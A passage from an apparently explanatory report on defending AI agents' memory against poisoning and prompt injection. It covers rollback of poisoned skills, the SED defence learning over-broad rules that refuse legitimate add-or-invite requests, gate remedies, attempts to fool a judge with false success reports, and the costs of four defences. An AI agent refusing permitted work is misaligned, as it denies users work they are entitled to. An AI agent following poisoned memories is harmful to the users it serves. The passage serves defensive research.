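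A skill that omits the row count would pass the ordinary success check, so a retest has to look for the missing step or compare the old skill with one made only from genuine records. The comparison is possible only if the system kept those records after writing the skill.

Following every link can take a lot of work. If the agent had used the contact-list skill on 500 jobs, it would have 500 records to check, including many that the missing step never affected. Removing them all would be simpler but would discard a lot of good experience. An attacker might exploit such mass removal by getting an honest record flagged as poisoned. Ding and colleagues list rollback, the ability to restore an earlier state, as an attack surface.

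Deletion also can't restore rows the agent has already lost from a customer's file, and it can't recall data the agent has sent elsewhere. The links can at least show which jobs someone needs to check.

### When a defence learns to refuse ordinary requests

Rules that a defence generates for itself need the same scrutiny. Noor and Jiang found that SED learned to refuse many legitimate requests to add or invite people after just one real attack.

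More poisoned episodes didn't broaden the rule. During later ordinary use, the success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and still affected requests to add several people at once.

SED can also write a restrictive rule with no attacker involved, because its judge sometimes classed a legitimate action, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

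They tested two remedies. One shows SED a similar but legitimate action when it writes the rule, an idea taken from another defence, Membrane. The other is a gate that tests each rule before SED stores it:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action.
2. A fixed check looks for a condition about who made the request, and a model judges whether the rule would block any of the eight.
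3. If the rule is too broad, the gate sends it back for rewriting, at most twice.
4. SED stores the new version if it is narrow enough and still detects the original attack. If no version passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack.

The table gives the percentage of legitimate requests completed. Nemotron is the model from the main experiment, and its poisoned baseline comes from the second batch of runs.

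| Condition | Nemotron | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52 | 44 |
| Legitimate example added | 82 | 72 |
| Gate | 88 | 60 |
| Not poisoned | 100 | 100 |

Both remedies helped, and the hidden instruction never succeeded in these conditions. Which remedy worked better depended on the model. The gate has the practical advantage that nobody has to choose the legitimate example by hand.

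On Nemotron, the gate left 15 rules alone because they were already narrow, fixed nine and failed to fix one. But the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule explicitly allowed it. Tests therefore need to cover how the agent applies a rule as well as how the rule is worded.

The gate may not transfer easily to other procedures. Its fixed check looks specifically for rules about adding or inviting people or granting access. The eight requests also cover the same kinds of action as the final tests, although the model that wrote the requests never saw those tests. A gate for data-cleaning skills would need its own definition of what counts as too broad.

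Noor and Jiang also tried to deceive SED's judge with ten false reports that a harmful action had succeeded. The judge rejected all of them, apparently because it assessed the agent's actions and ignored the claims in the text. A success check that worked this way might also resist fake success messages, but ten cases with one judge are weak evidence.

### The cost on ordinary work

Most of an agent's work involves no attack, so even a small cost on ordinary tasks adds up. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this cost for four simple defences:

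- Sanitisation blocks messages that match eight patterns typical of prompt injection.
- Provenance checking blocks messages that didn't come from the user.
- Anomaly detection has a model judge each message before the system extracts memories from it.
- A reranker has a model judge each memory after the search retrieves it, and leaves out those it distrusts.

The agent read parts of five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each condition three times with the same model and no attacks. The change in accuracy was measured on the 200 questions that had an answer in the conversations.

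| Defence | Items blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gains as a benefit, because blocking a message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards. Even provenance checking, which blocked nothing, differed from the baseline by 9 points on one conversation.

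The result for provenance checking is weak evidence of its drawbacks in practice, because the conversations contain no information about where messages came from. The software therefore treated every message as the user's and had nothing to block.

The reranker did more damage than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found that only two had been withheld for good reason. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times, because the agent could usually manage without them.

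An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered performance by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions, and the remaining 1.5 were too small to distinguish from zero.

Other defences have had much worse side effects. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. Karunanidhi's heavier trust weight removed nearly all the useful evidence that came from untrusted sources.

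The 4.5% figure is also a poor guide to the cost of protecting procedural memory, because Bhowmik tested only remembered conversations. A record of a long task contains far more text than a remembered sentence, so a model that checks every retrieved record would use more tokens. If the agent loses its only record of how to do a job, it may have to work out the procedure again. Searching for counterexamples, debating rules and retesting skills after a deletion would add model calls.
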